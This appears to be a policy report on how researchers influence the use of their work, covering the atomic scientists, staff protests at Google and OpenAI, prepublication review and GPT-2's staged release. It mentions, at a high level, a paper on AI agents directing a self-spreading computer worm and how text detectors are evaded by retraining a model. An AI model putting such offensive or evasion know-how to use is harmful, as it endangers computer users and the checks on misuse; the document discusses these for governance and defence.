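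### Szilard's threat to publish, 1940

In the autumn of 1939 a new federal committee on uranium promised money for the chain-reaction experiments that Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi were planning at Columbia, but the money had not arrived by the spring of 1940. Szilard drafted a letter for Albert Einstein to sign, warning the White House that without the funds Szilard would publish a paper explaining how a chain reaction in uranium could work. *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* calls the letter "political blackmail" and reports that the physicists received their money soon afterwards.

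Szilard's threat to publish was strange, because he had spent years asking other physicists to keep quiet so that their work would not help the German scientists he feared. But officials could not be sure he was bluffing. The only evidence that the threat worked is the timing of the payment. The committee had already promised the money, and Germany's invasion of Denmark and Norway in April gave Washington another reason to hurry. The threat probably got Szilard the payment sooner, but it did not change policy.

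Szilard's threat depended on his freedom to publish, which he was trying to persuade physicists to give up. A few months later, a journal editor would have sent his paper to Gregory Breit's committee of physicists, which would have held it back. After the army took over the bomb project in 1942, the law required secrecy, so a scientist who threatened to publish would have been threatening to commit a crime. Officials could have prosecuted him instead of providing money. By 1945, when Szilard wanted to stop the bombing of Japan, he could only argue against it and collect signatures.

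Security researchers make an accepted form of the threat to publish when they give a software maker a deadline to fix a flaw before they disclose it. Independent researchers can do the same with a flaw in an AI model, but an employee who did this with her company's secrets would break her contract.

### Project Maven and its reversal

In March 2018, the public learned that Google was working on Project Maven, in which the US Defense Department used AI to analyse drone footage. In April, 3,000 employees signed a letter opposing it, and IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* (2026) reports that the number eventually reached roughly 4,000. Several resigned. Google's leaders resisted at first, but in June they announced that the company would not renew the contract. They also published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violates international norms. In October, Google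 withdrew from bidding for JEDI, a large military cloud-computing contract.

The staff had asked for something specific and got it. Concern about customers may also have contributed. Belfield points out that Google depends on the public using its services far more than a company like Palantir, which sells to large clients. The Defense Department lost little because Palantir took over the work, as Lovely reports in *AI Worker Power is Near Its Peak*.

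Google removed its pledge on weapons and surveillance in February 2025, less than seven years after making it. Hassabis co-wrote the blog post explaining the decision, and the post cited global competition in AI.

A year later the Defense Department was pressing AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to agree without guarantees against mass surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and the government labelled the company a "supply chain risk". OpenAI and xAI signed deals. At Google, AI staff wrote to the chief scientist, Jeff Dean, asking him to stop any deal that allowed either use. More than 100 had signed the letter when the press reported it, according to Firstpost's *Amid Anthropic–Pentagon clash, Google employees urges company to steer clear*.

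On 27 April 2026 more than 600 Google employees asked the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to refuse all classified work, arguing that on secret networks harmful uses could occur without Google's knowledge. Financial Express' *‘We call on you, Sundar’* (2026) reports that over 20 directors and vice presidents were among them. Google signed an agreement for classified work the same day.

Google's contract with the Pentagon allows "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no veto over the government's decisions, according to The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon*. Google also agreed to adjust its safety filters at the government's request. The contract describes the models as not intended for domestic mass surveillance or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI said this wording had no legal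 weight.

*Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) collects several explanations for the different result. Layoffs had made technology workers less secure. Laura Nolan, an engineer who had resigned over Maven, said that Google had since closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder for staff to organise. Rivals had already accepted similar terms. The most important difference may be that the government had shown with Anthropic what it might do to a company that refused. This made giving in to employees much riskier for Google, even if they could have hurt the company as much as in 2018.

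Staff also lacked the information they needed to threaten resignation before Google signed the deal. Alex Turner, a DeepMind research scientist who spent months campaigning against it, wrote in Transformer's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind Pentagon deal then quit* that Google never announced the deal internally and that he found out from a Signal group at 11:45 pm. Senior managers had told him that Google would not sign.

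OpenAI faced a stronger reaction to its own military contract. Employees objected, at least one senior person resigned and customers boycotted ChatGPT. Sam Altman then apologised for a deal he called "sloppy and opportunistic" and said that the company would renegotiate parts of it. This fits Belfield's view that companies are more vulnerable when the public buys their products, but it is unclear how much the staff added to the pressure from customers.

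### One irreplaceable person

Turner had decided early on that Google would not care if 100 ordinary research engineers quit. In his essay *Why I left Google DeepMind* (2026), he explains that he looked instead for the few people the company could not easily replace, above all Dean, who helped lead the development of Gemini. About 250 people signed Turner's petition to Dean. Dean publicly supported Anthropic in a court filing, but Turner does not think Dean used his position to stop Google's deal.

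Dean left Google in August 2026. The Straits Times' *Google AI veterans depart in seismic leadership shift* (2026) reports that he took at least three prominent colleagues to a new company, Discovery Loop, in which Google invested. Turner notes that no public information connects the departure with the Pentagon. The Pentagon contract remained in place after Dean left, but this is weak evidence about whether Turner's plan could have worked. A departure can change an employer's decision only if the employer knows beforehand that the decision will make the person leave, and as far as outsiders know, Dean never threatened to leave over the contract.

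Other DeepMind staff tried to act together. In the spring of 2026, British employees voted to unionise. They wanted Google to promise not to develop technology whose main purpose is to cause harm, to set up an independent ethics body, and to let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Lovely reports that they were considering "research strikes", in which they would continue making minor updates but avoid work likely to improve Gemini much. Google would find such a strike hard to detect and therefore hard to punish, but its managers might also not realise there was a dispute to settle.

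### The OpenAI staff revolt, November 2023

The most forceful threat to resign from an AI company came from OpenAI employees who wanted their chief executive reinstated. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Three days later more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman had an agreement to return within five days of his dismissal, and he was still chief executive three years later. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board.

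Nearly all of Belfield's conditions for bargaining power were present. The staff were almost unanimous, OpenAI could not have continued without them, and Microsoft had offered them all jobs, so they had little to lose by leaving. Neither the Google petitioners of 2026 nor the atomic scientists had a similar offer.

Employees also had a financial reason to want Altman back. They were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the crisis endangered the sale. Microsoft and other investors wanted him back too, and might have succeeded without the letter, but the prospect of OpenAI losing its staff must have made their efforts more urgent.

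The board's legal duty was to OpenAI's charitable mission, not to its investors, so in this case employees used their power to defeat the people whose job was to restrain the company. The directors had given almost no details of what Altman had done, so most employees had to choose between a leader they knew and an accusation they could not check.

### Resignations and calls for a slower pace

In July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier", a public letter on the pace of AI development, drew individual signatures and endorsements from AI companies. In September Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, so he evidently gave up money by leaving. Within days Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and Sam Altman agreed with him. Demis Hassabis also agreed, according to IBTimes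 UK.

Coxon and the letter may not have caused this change. The report on the Hugging Face break-in had appeared two weeks before he resigned and had alarmed many more people, and Amodei may already have held this view. In any case, a company's endorsement is weak evidence of influence, because it requires no sacrifice until somebody has to slow down. METR's November findings suggest that Anthropic had not slowed down.

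*‘Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass’* (Collins, 2026) reported that a Google director had left over the Pentagon contracts by June. Turner resigned from DeepMind in June, and Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori followed in October. Kirsch had said in April that he felt "incredibly ashamed" of working there. According to Mint's *Google DeepMind Pentagon AI contract resignations*, he left because he thought Google's oversight was too weak for military and classified uses and current models were "not robust enough" for them.

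Before resigning, Liguori helped to organise a demonstration outside the London office in February, and after the April agreement she used sick leave and holiday to stop working. *The DeepMind Engineer Who Quit Over Gaza*, published by HR NEWS, quotes her as concluding, "We should have gone on strike this year." She worked on routing electricity through power grids, so her absence alone would have had little effect on the Pentagon.

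Google did not change its military agreements. *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* (Financial Express) reports Google's reply that it reviews such contracts under its AI principles and that employees have channels for raising concerns. Google partly relented on the lifelong ban on criticism that Liguori and Kirsch had made public, probably because of bad publicity, but this was a much smaller concession than giving up a government customer.

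Researchers who resign can no longer exert influence by withholding their labour. Brookings' *Researchers united* observes that others will replace those who leave, often with similar ideas. The replacements may also be less troubled by the policy that prompted the resignations. Suppose 200 of a laboratory's 1,000 researchers oppose military work and half of them quit. If only 5% of their replacements oppose it, the share of opponents falls from 20% to 10.5%, leaving fewer people to sign the next petition.

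People can have good reasons to resign that are unrelated to influence. Liguori could no longer enter the office without feeling disgust, according to Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026). A resignation can also inform the public if the person is allowed to explain it. Officials kept Joseph Rotblat from explaining his in 1944, and Google's clause could have had a similar effect if Liguori and Kirsch had obeyed it.

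### Power used to build the bomb

With the atomic scientists in mind, Belfield has since advised AI experts not to give up their power too easily. Governments needed physicists first to argue for a crash programme and then to carry it out. He thinks AI researchers could likewise decline to join a race that politicians tell them is inevitable.

One reply is that the atomic scientists kept their power and used it very effectively to get a bomb built, because they overestimated how close Germany was to having one. Szilard's 1940 threat to publish supports this reply, since he used the best leverage he ever had to speed up the research whose results he later tried to restrain.

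Belfield answered that the physicists gave up their power later, when the reason for the race had gone. Almost nobody left the bomb project in 1945. After President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, Fermi and Hans Bethe worked on it even though both had opposed it. The reply he was answering seems right about the years before Pearl Harbor, and Belfield seems right about the years after Germany's defeat. Hardly anyone tried refusing to work on either weapon, though refusal might not have stopped them, since Edward Teller and others were eager to continue.

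When DeepMind's founders sold the company to Google in 2014, they won promises that they could not enforce and later lost. They turned down an offer from Facebook that would have paid them twice as much. In exchange, Google agreed that no military would use their technology and that an independent ethics board would govern any artificial general intelligence they built. The board met once, in 2015. Lovely recounts that the founders tried to break away in 2017 but stayed after Google raised their pay and their staff's.

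### When AI systems do the research

In 2020 Belfield was unsure how long AI researchers would remain scarce. Estimates of the number of qualified people ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000. He expected universities and online courses to train more researchers, but thought growing demand might absorb them.

Software now supplies some of the new research labor. Lovely argues that AI researchers are near the peak of their power, because once AI systems can do all AI research, companies will be able to replace their most expensive employees with computer chips. If so, researchers who want to use their leverage would have to do so before then.

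The companies' own figures suggest they are moving quickly in this direction. Anthropic said that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026 and "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

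These figures measure work done and are much weaker evidence of whether a company could manage without its staff. Anthropic used its own models to rate who was leading the work, and people supervised the work that Claude led. Writing most of the code is different from deciding what to build. At OpenAI, people still set research priorities, and more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours needed human intervention. Both companies also have a commercial interest in reporting that their models can do research.

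Partial automation need not reduce researchers' power in proportion. Suppose a project has ten steps and AI systems can do eight of them. If only people can do the other two, a strike by those people stops the project just as a strike by the whole staff would have before. Researchers lose this power when the systems can do all ten steps tolerably well, because a strike then only slows the company down. Until then, the smaller group of people who still hold it might find it easier to agree among themselves, but a company would also find it cheaper to pay a dozen people to stay than a thousand.

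The labour market of 2026 is consistent with this so far. Laboratories were competing for a few senior researchers, while layoffs elsewhere in the industry made ordinary engineers' jobs less secure. Discovery Loop, the company Dean left Google to start, plans to automate machine-learning research.

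## Review before publication, from conference checklists to government boards

Researchers who object to how others use their work can resign or strike, but usually only after somebody else has decided how to use it. Prepublication review can give them an earlier chance to affect that decision. In this kind of review, somebody other than the authors examines a paper for possible harm before it appears, and either advises the authors or decides for them.

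How much say authors keep depends on who decides, what test they apply, at what stage of the work they apply it, whether the decision can be appealed, and whether the authors take part. In 1940, physicists on Gregory Breit's committee judged other physicists' finished papers. Later controls range from a question on a conference form to proposals that could make some AI research a crime.

### Advice and checklists

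In March 2019, a few weeks after OpenAI held back GPT-2, Partnership on AI and OpenAI invited AI researchers to a dinner at which they acted as the review panel of an imaginary company. One of the inventions they reviewed was a system that finds software flaws automatically. *When Is It Appropriate to Publish High-Stakes AI Research?*, by Leibowicz, Adler and Eckersley, reports a survey of 20 researchers taken afterwards. Some still thought openness was best in almost all cases, some favoured review before publication, and some preferred sharing within trusted groups. They agreed that if the field restricts publication, every organisation should follow the same rules.

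There are practical reasons to want common rules. In one hypothetical from Partnership on AI, a team withholds its training data as too dangerous to release, and a conference that requires public data rejects the paper. In another, a researcher who holds back a discovery loses the credit because she has nowhere to register it. Breit had planned for the problem of credit in 1940 by promising to publish papers later with their original dates.

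Partnership on AI's *Managing the Risks of AI Research* (2021) made six recommendations. Researchers should report more about their work, including its purpose, possible consequences and use of computing power, and make a habit of discussing consequences. Research leaders should consider consequences earlier in a project and commend staff who point out bad ones. Conferences and journals should add consequences to their peer review criteria and set up a separate process for judging papers by risk. Only the last recommendation would create a real review, and Partnership on AI listed access to qualified reviewers among the unsolved problems and warned of a false sense of security.

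NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences, required a broader impact statement in 2020 and introduced a checklist in 2021. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (2024) reproduces the checklist item that requires authors to state whether their paper describes safeguards for the responsible release of data or models with a high risk of misuse. The guidance mentions usage rules, access restrictions and safety filters, and notes that effective safeguards are hard to provide.

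Under the conference rules printed in *FormCoach* (2025), organisers reject a paper without review if its checklist is missing. Answering "no" or "not applicable" is generally not a reason for rejection, and reviewers treat the answers as one factor among several.

Authors can answer the checklist question in a single sentence. *JudgmentBench* (2026) answers "yes" and points to an appendix. *Characterizing Learning in Deep Neural Networks using Tractable Algorithmic Complexity Analysis* (2026) answers "not applicable", explaining that its authors released only analysis code. Both answers look reasonable. But the question covers only data and models, so a paper that described a new attack method in words and released neither could also answer "not applicable".

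The best figures on how authors treat such questions come from another conference, EMNLP, which covers language technology and has its own checklist. ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) announced that completed checklists would appear with accepted papers. *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?* (2026) then analysed 1,809 of them. Over half the authors disregarded the question about risks, although they apparently knew their answers would be public. Compliance was better on questions about reproducibility. The analysis treats disregarding the risk question as a breach of computer scientists' professional code of ethics, which seems harsh on authors whose papers carry no risk worth mentioning.

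People who build AI agents for attacking computer systems do not have that excuse. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (2025) examined the ethics discussions in their papers. Researchers protected their own laboratory environment in 91% of the papers and recognised the potential for misuse in 57%, but documented both a weighing of harms and benefits and an explicit decision in only 7%. They released code or prompts with half of the papers. Of the 31 papers in which researchers recognised the potential for misuse, 77% contained no concrete countermeasure. Some researchers may have thought hard about these issues without writing their reasoning down, but a reviewer can judge only from the paper.

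### A university's review of a computer worm

In June 2026, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, from the University of Toronto and elsewhere, released *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*. AI agents direct the worm, a malicious program that copies itself from machine to machine. The paper describes the dangers before its introduction. The researchers had sought guidance from several university offices and told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. They say these conversations shaped their containment of the worm, plans for access and choices about publication.

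The team left out parts of the method, details of the software and some experimental details that readers did not need in order to understand the results. They considered how much each omission would hamper other researchers. They kept the code private, under the university's oversight, and promised to publish their test environment so that others could try out defences. They were also working with the university to set up a process for vetted researchers to request the program. They had also decided during the research not to add features that would mainly have helped criminals.

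This is a much more serious effort than a checklist answer, and the paper reports a reasoned decision of the kind that *Recognition Without Mitigation* rarely found. But Guan and colleagues were still judging their own work, and they write that they themselves concluded that the benefits outweighed the risks. They describe guidance from the university but mention no vote, veto or appeal. The process worked because they chose to seek guidance, and a less careful team could have posted everything online without asking anybody.

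It also depends on what staff in the university offices know. Few universities employ anyone who can estimate how much a paragraph would help a malware writer. Partnership on AI has suggested a shared pool of advisers, including security specialists, social scientists, members of affected communities and science-fiction writers, all bound by non-disclosure agreements. This would help small institutions most, since they cannot afford an elaborate review of their own.

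### The NSA and the cryptographers

Cryptographers faced a more powerful reviewer, the US government. When university researchers began to publish important work on codes in the 1970s, the NSA worried that the work would teach foreign governments to protect their messages. The US government could already forbid inventors to disclose a patent application, and in 1978 it issued such a secrecy order for a cipher device designed by George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee. It withdrew the order within a few months, after he and his university protested.

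The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then sought an agreement. The American Council on Education, an association of universities, convened a study group of mathematicians, computer scientists and administrators, with the NSA's chief lawyer as a member. In 1981 the group recommended a voluntary trial. Authors would send the NSA their papers on cryptography, and the agency would reply promptly and explain any change it wanted as far as secrecy allowed. If an author and the agency disagreed, a committee of five would give its opinion. The NSA's director would choose two members, and the president's science adviser would choose the other three from a list supplied by the National Academy of Sciences. Neither authors nor journals had to comply.

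Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented. He thought even voluntary restraints would damage research the public needed for its own privacy.

The scheme formally left authors nearly all the power, but the NSA often could not explain why a paper was dangerous without revealing which codes it used or could break. Authors could therefore hardly argue against an objection, and had to take it on trust or ignore it.

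Voluntary review can also leave the decision to a researcher's employer instead of the researcher. In 1989 Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by one of its researchers, Ralph Merkle. The agency asked the company not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But an outside reviewer already had a copy and gave it to the programmer John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet, apparently against Merkle's wishes.

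### The bird flu papers, 2011–12

In 2011, two teams with US federal funding made forms of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch influenza much as people do. Ron Fouchier, who led the team in Rotterdam, submitted a paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison submitted one to *Nature*. The US government referred both papers to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts that could give advice but could not forbid publication.

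The board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general findings without the details that would let someone repeat the experiments, because it thought the harm from misuse could be exceptionally large. The journals were prepared to consider this if the government found a way to give the missing details to scientists and health officials who needed them, but officials could not find a workable way to do so. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization, attended by both lead researchers, favoured publishing the papers in full after a delay.

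In March the board considered revised versions and heard from Fouchier and Kawaoka in person. It voted unanimously to recommend publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to recommend publishing Fouchier's. The majority said the revised papers did not appear to contain anything that would immediately enable misuse. They also cited new evidence suggesting that knowing the mutations could help health authorities watch for dangerous strains, and noted that countries that share virus samples expect to share in the results.

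Fouchier had also explained that, contrary to a widespread impression, ferrets that caught the altered virus through the air had not died of it. So the authors seem to have changed the outcome by giving the board facts it had lacked in the autumn, which meets a strict test of influence better than most of the atomic scientists' efforts did.

The failure of selective sharing also helped them, because it left the board to choose between publishing everything and publishing almost nothing, a harder choice than the one it had faced before. Michael Osterholm, a member of the board, complained afterwards that the organisers had arranged the March meeting to produce the result it did. The Dutch government also made Fouchier apply for an export licence before he could publish. He applied under protest and received the licence in April. The papers appeared in May and June.

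The board saw the work only after Fouchier had described his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011, so nobody could withhold the news that such a virus was possible. The viruses also already existed, and deleting paragraphs from a paper did not reduce the risk of a laboratory accident.

### What American biology policy requires now

Under the US policy of July 2026, the main review happens before the work begins. Institutional and national bodies examine the proposal, and the funding agency decides. The policy's seven funding bans would probably have prevented Fouchier and Kawaoka from receiving federal money for their experiments.

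The policy does not generally require scientists to submit finished papers to the government. Purely computational work is mostly exempt, so these bodies would review few AI papers at any stage.

Early review keeps scientists from spending years on results they cannot publish, and it leaves fewer people with a dangerous secret to keep. Leibowicz and colleagues report that participants at the 2019 dinner likewise said it is easier to change an AI project during design than to restrict access to its results. But early reviewers have to judge findings that do not exist yet. The researchers at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals had used their drug-design model for years before realizing it could propose poisons, and a board reading their original plans might well have missed this too.

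Early review also changes what scientists can argue, because when they apply for a grant they can only predict their results. In 2012, by contrast, Fouchier had already done his experiments and could tell the board what had happened to his ferrets.

### Proposals for compulsory review of AI research

Some researchers want governments to control AI research itself. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a draft treaty to stop work towards AI that is much smarter than people at every mental task. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the computing power used to train models. An international office would classify sensitive research as controlled or prohibited. Scientists would have to make controlled research available to the office for review. Governments would have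 to prevent prohibited research in their territory, and could not help anyone fund, teach or publish it.

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". They think it is necessary here because the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability has been falling by about two-thirds each year. After three years at that rate, a training run that needs 16 advanced chips today would need less than one. Governments can watch large data centres, but they could hardly watch every home computer, and Scher and colleagues do not want them to.

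Scher's later study of how to check compliance describes two stages of review, in which researchers in high-risk fields would register their plans in advance and submit their results before publishing them. Automated classifiers could do much of the checking. Scher expects registration mainly to prevent accidental violations. It would also remove an excuse for prohibited work, because anyone who did such work would have had to avoid registration.

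In the United States, such a system would face a constitutional challenge. American courts rarely let the government stop a publication in advance, and in 1971 the Supreme Court refused to do so for the Pentagon Papers. The draft treaty cites the secrecy rule of the 1946 Atomic Energy Act as a precedent, but Scher and colleagues acknowledge that nobody knows whether that rule is constitutional when applied to private citizens' own work. The Supreme Court might have settled the question in the *Progressive* case if the government had not dropped it. A treaty that banned only the experiments would be easier to defend than one that also banned writing about them.

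The boundary of prohibited research is also unclear. The draft restricts work that would "materially advance" AI towards superintelligence and permits work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis. A hospital team might find a way to train its model to recognise a rare tumour from ten scans instead of ten thousand. If the method worked equally well on text, it would be both a medical advance and a general one. Under the draft, the team could ask the international office which category applied or ask it to change the definition, but that office also sets the definition.

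The draft would also restrict research that undermines monitoring of the treaty. This is understandable, but security systems usually improve because outsiders find and publish their weaknesses. A researcher who discovered how to fool the inspectors' equipment could report it through the secure channel that the draft requires for accidental discoveries. If officials then did nothing, she could not pressure them by publishing the flaw, as researchers can with ordinary software flaws.

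Even a fairly accurate reviewer would hold back many harmless papers. If 100 of 10,000 submitted papers are dangerous, a reviewer who catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the rest would hold back 90 dangerous papers and 495 harmless ones. About 85% of the papers held would be harmless. An appeal that cleared four out of five of those harmless papers, and mistakenly cleared one in ten of the dangerous ones, would release 396 harmless papers and nine dangerous ones, leaving 99 harmless and 81 dangerous papers on hold. Whether the appeal is worthwhile depends on how much harm the nine papers could do, but without it most of the burden falls on people who pose no danger.

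Enforcement may be the hardest problem. Scher cites an estimate that researchers developed about half of the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with less computing power than that of eight advanced chips. He knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small. Review before publication would mostly restrain people who obey the law, because those doing secret research do not submit papers.

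Scher thinks a ban might reduce work on frontier AI to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, because most researchers want legal jobs and public recognition, though he calls the figure speculative. A rule can slow a field considerably without catching every offender, especially when researchers build on each other's published results. But he also warns that governments could use the interviews, inspections and monitoring that enforce the ban to silence legitimate research or political opponents. In the draft treaty, Scher and colleagues reply that superintelligence controlled by a few people would threaten freedom much more. This will persuade only readers who already think someone is likely to build superintelligence soon.

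### Use conditions and vetoes

*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* starts from the opposite concern, that researchers have too little power to stop others from misusing their work. It proposes a formal veto that would cover the transfer and deployment of research but not inquiry or publication. A veto would require a defined trigger, such as credible evidence of military use, surveillance of marginalised groups or a breach of international law. A committee would decide, with appeals and protection from retaliation.

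The paper describes several ways to establish such powers without new treaties. A university could license a face-recognition system on condition that nobody uses it for mass surveillance, require the licensee to report annually and reserve the right to inspect its premises. Conferences could print authors' conditions with their papers and treat ignoring them as unethical. Funders could require institutions to set up veto committees and stop funding any that broke the rules.

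These measures differ greatly in strength. The university's licence is a contract, so the university can enforce it in court if it finds out about a breach and can afford to sue. A condition printed in a paper binds almost nobody, because copyright protects the text and the code but not the idea. An arms company that reads about a method can write its own program. Use conditions therefore work best for things people must get from the researchers, such as weights, data or a patented technique.

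*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* is also inconsistent about publication. The committee's power is meant to leave publication alone, but the paper's sample grant condition would have the committee review all funded research on autonomous systems before publication as well as before licensing, which could delay publication. The paper's precedents also give limited support, because medical ethics boards can stop an experiment but, as the paper notes, have no authority over how others use the published findings.

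A small mathematical model in the paper makes the case for a veto look stronger than it is. Without a veto, responsibility is divided among everyone in a chain of decisions. With six people or organisations in the chain and the model's standard settings, only about 13% of that responsibility can be enforced. With a veto, the share rises to 100%, but only because the model assumes that a veto always works.

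It is also unclear how much power individual researchers would gain. The sample committee has at least two faculty members, one specialist in ethics or policy and two representatives of communities that the technology might affect. Under the paper's proposal, those communities would lead, with good reason, since people who live under surveillance know things about it that its designers do not. But a researcher whose work was under review would have at most one vote in five, and none if the committee barred members with a conflict of interest.

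### Which forms leave researchers a say

| Form of review | Who decides | Test | Stage | What the authors can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS checklist | Authors, then ordinary reviewers | Whether risky data or models have safeguards | Submission | Answer the question themselves |
| University process for the worm | Authors, with advice | Whether details help science more than criminals | During the work and before release | Make the final choice |
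| NSA scheme of 1981 | Authors or their employer | Harm to national security | Before publication | Ask a committee for its opinion, or refuse |
| Bird flu board | Journals, on the board's advice | Risk of misuse against benefit to health | After submission | Give evidence and revise the paper |
| US biology policy of 2026 | Funding agency | Seven banned outcomes, and a judgement of risk | Before funding | Make the case in a proposal, without a vote |
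| Draft AI treaty | International office and governments | Progress towards superintelligence, or harm to monitoring | Before and during research | Ask for clarification or a new definition |
| Proposed veto committee | Committee with community members | Military use, abusive surveillance or illegality | Before transfer, and sometimes publication | Appeal |

The checklist, the university process and the NSA scheme leave authors the most control, but they also do the least to restrain an author who does not care about the risks. A field that relies on them is exposed to the unilateralist's curse, since one careless team can publish what all the others withheld. There is a good case for moving some decisions away from authors, who have careers to consider and may overvalue their own work.

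Researchers can keep some influence after losing the final decision. Fouchier and Kawaoka had no vote in 2012, but they knew the objections to their papers, answered them before the people who would vote, and got a second decision. Cryptographers could legally ignore the NSA, but they found it difficult to change the agency's mind because they could not see its reasons. A researcher may therefore gain more from a hearing where she is told the reasons than from a right to refuse that her employer can give away.

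The draft treaty would leave researchers with the least influence. They could ask questions, but governments would set the categories, and the articles on research do not give an author a hearing before the international office. Researchers would also lose bargaining power, because threatening to stop work can put pressure on a company that needs their next result, but not on a government that has forbidden it.

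## Staged release and access by application

The board that reviewed the bird flu papers in 2012 had to choose between publishing nearly everything and publishing nearly nothing. AI developers have tried two intermediate options. In a staged release, they make a model available in steps and use the time between them to watch for misuse and prepare defences. Under controlled access, outsiders apply to a gatekeeper for access.

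### GPT-2, February to November 2019

OpenAI trained its text-writing model GPT-2 in four sizes. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), the company worried that people might use the larger ones to write fake news, impersonate others by email or automate abuse on social media. It released the smallest first and planned to use what it learned from each release to decide about the next.

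| Month in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI released with the model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | Code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four sizes |
| August | 774 million | The first version of its report |
| November | 1.5 billion | An updated report and code for a detector |

Between stages of the release, OpenAI measured how well software could tell GPT-2's text from human writing. Half of the test samples came from the model, so guessing would have scored 50%. A simple detector that looked only at words and pairs of words scored 88% on the smallest model's text and 74% on the largest's. A detector that OpenAI made by retraining a different language model scored about 95% on the largest. Attackers can also make detection harder by retraining the model that writes the text. One detector that scored between 83% and 85% fell to 76% after OpenAI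 retrained GPT-2 on Amazon reviews without updating the detector.

Four outside partner institutions studied GPT-2. They either received the larger models under a legal agreement that ruled out commercial use or generated text through a secure interface. One of them, a centre on terrorism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, retrained GPT-2 on four collections of extremist writing and found that it learned each ideology fairly quickly. Grover, a model that can both write and detect fake articles, failed to detect most of the text GPT-2 generated after this retraining, but it almost never classified human writing as machine-generated.

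Even a detector that weak can expose someone who posts a lot of machine-written text. If it catches 2% of such posts, and each catch is independent, it has about a 98% chance of catching at least one of 200. But false alarms have to be extremely rare, because a detector that wrongly flagged one human post in 1,000 would have about an 18% chance of flagging at least one of a person's 200 posts.

At Cornell University, Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain tested whether people found news articles written by GPT-2 credible. They had three sizes of the model continue a real *New York Times* story, then picked the three or four most readable of each model's 20 attempts. Readers found the 355-million-parameter model's articles credible about 66% of the time. They found the two larger models' articles credible around 75% of the time, which was statistically similar to the rate for the real article.

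Kreps and McCain then repeated the study without choosing the best attempts by hand, since a spammer would be unlikely to read every message before sending it. Readers who noticed factual mistakes often explained them away because the story seemed plausible. Increasing the model's size from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the previous increase. This was probably the best argument for the final release, because anyone could already download the 774-million-parameter model.

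OpenAI also monitored forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no serious attempt, and those involved seemed to know little about machine learning. Solaiman and colleagues think press coverage of the February announcement prompted the talk. If so, OpenAI's warning created an attention hazard, though apparently a harmless one. They admit that skilled criminals or governments would be much harder to spot, and that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and other language models.

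By November, outsiders had rebuilt the model. Two Brown University students published their copy. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, had planned to publish his but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. Crootof writes that Leahy wanted to help establish norms for responsible release. She also lists companies and laboratories that held back their own models that year, including the team behind Grover, which was partly persuaded by OpenAI's argument.

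People who approved of OpenAI's caution could point to these imitators. Critics accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to get attention, and some suggested that it rename itself "ClosedAI". Nine months without visible misuse is consistent with either view, since the delay may have helped people prepare or the model may never have been very dangerous. The experiment would be easier to judge if OpenAI had named in advance a detection rate or a credibility rating at which it would stop. The delay probably did little to prevent misuse. It was more useful as an example to other developers, and it had few drawbacks, although researchers who were not partners had to wait.

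A staged release also fails if somebody skips a stage. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before releasing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, whereas serious research on a model's social effects generally takes weeks or months, and sometimes years.

### Lending the use of a model

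At the end of a staged release, the developer permanently gives up control. In *Structured access*, Shevlane (2022) proposes that developers keep control by letting people use a model without giving them a copy. He compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

Shevlane's argument starts from a difficulty with withholding parts of a technology. People need a certain amount of knowledge to use it at all, and once they have that knowledge, they can use it for anything. Microsoft researchers faced this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model but left out the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users could not get replies from the chatbot unless they found substitute code online, which gave them full use of it. Shevlane thinks GPT-2's staged release had a similar flaw, because the smaller models were worse at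 harmless tasks as well as harmful ones.

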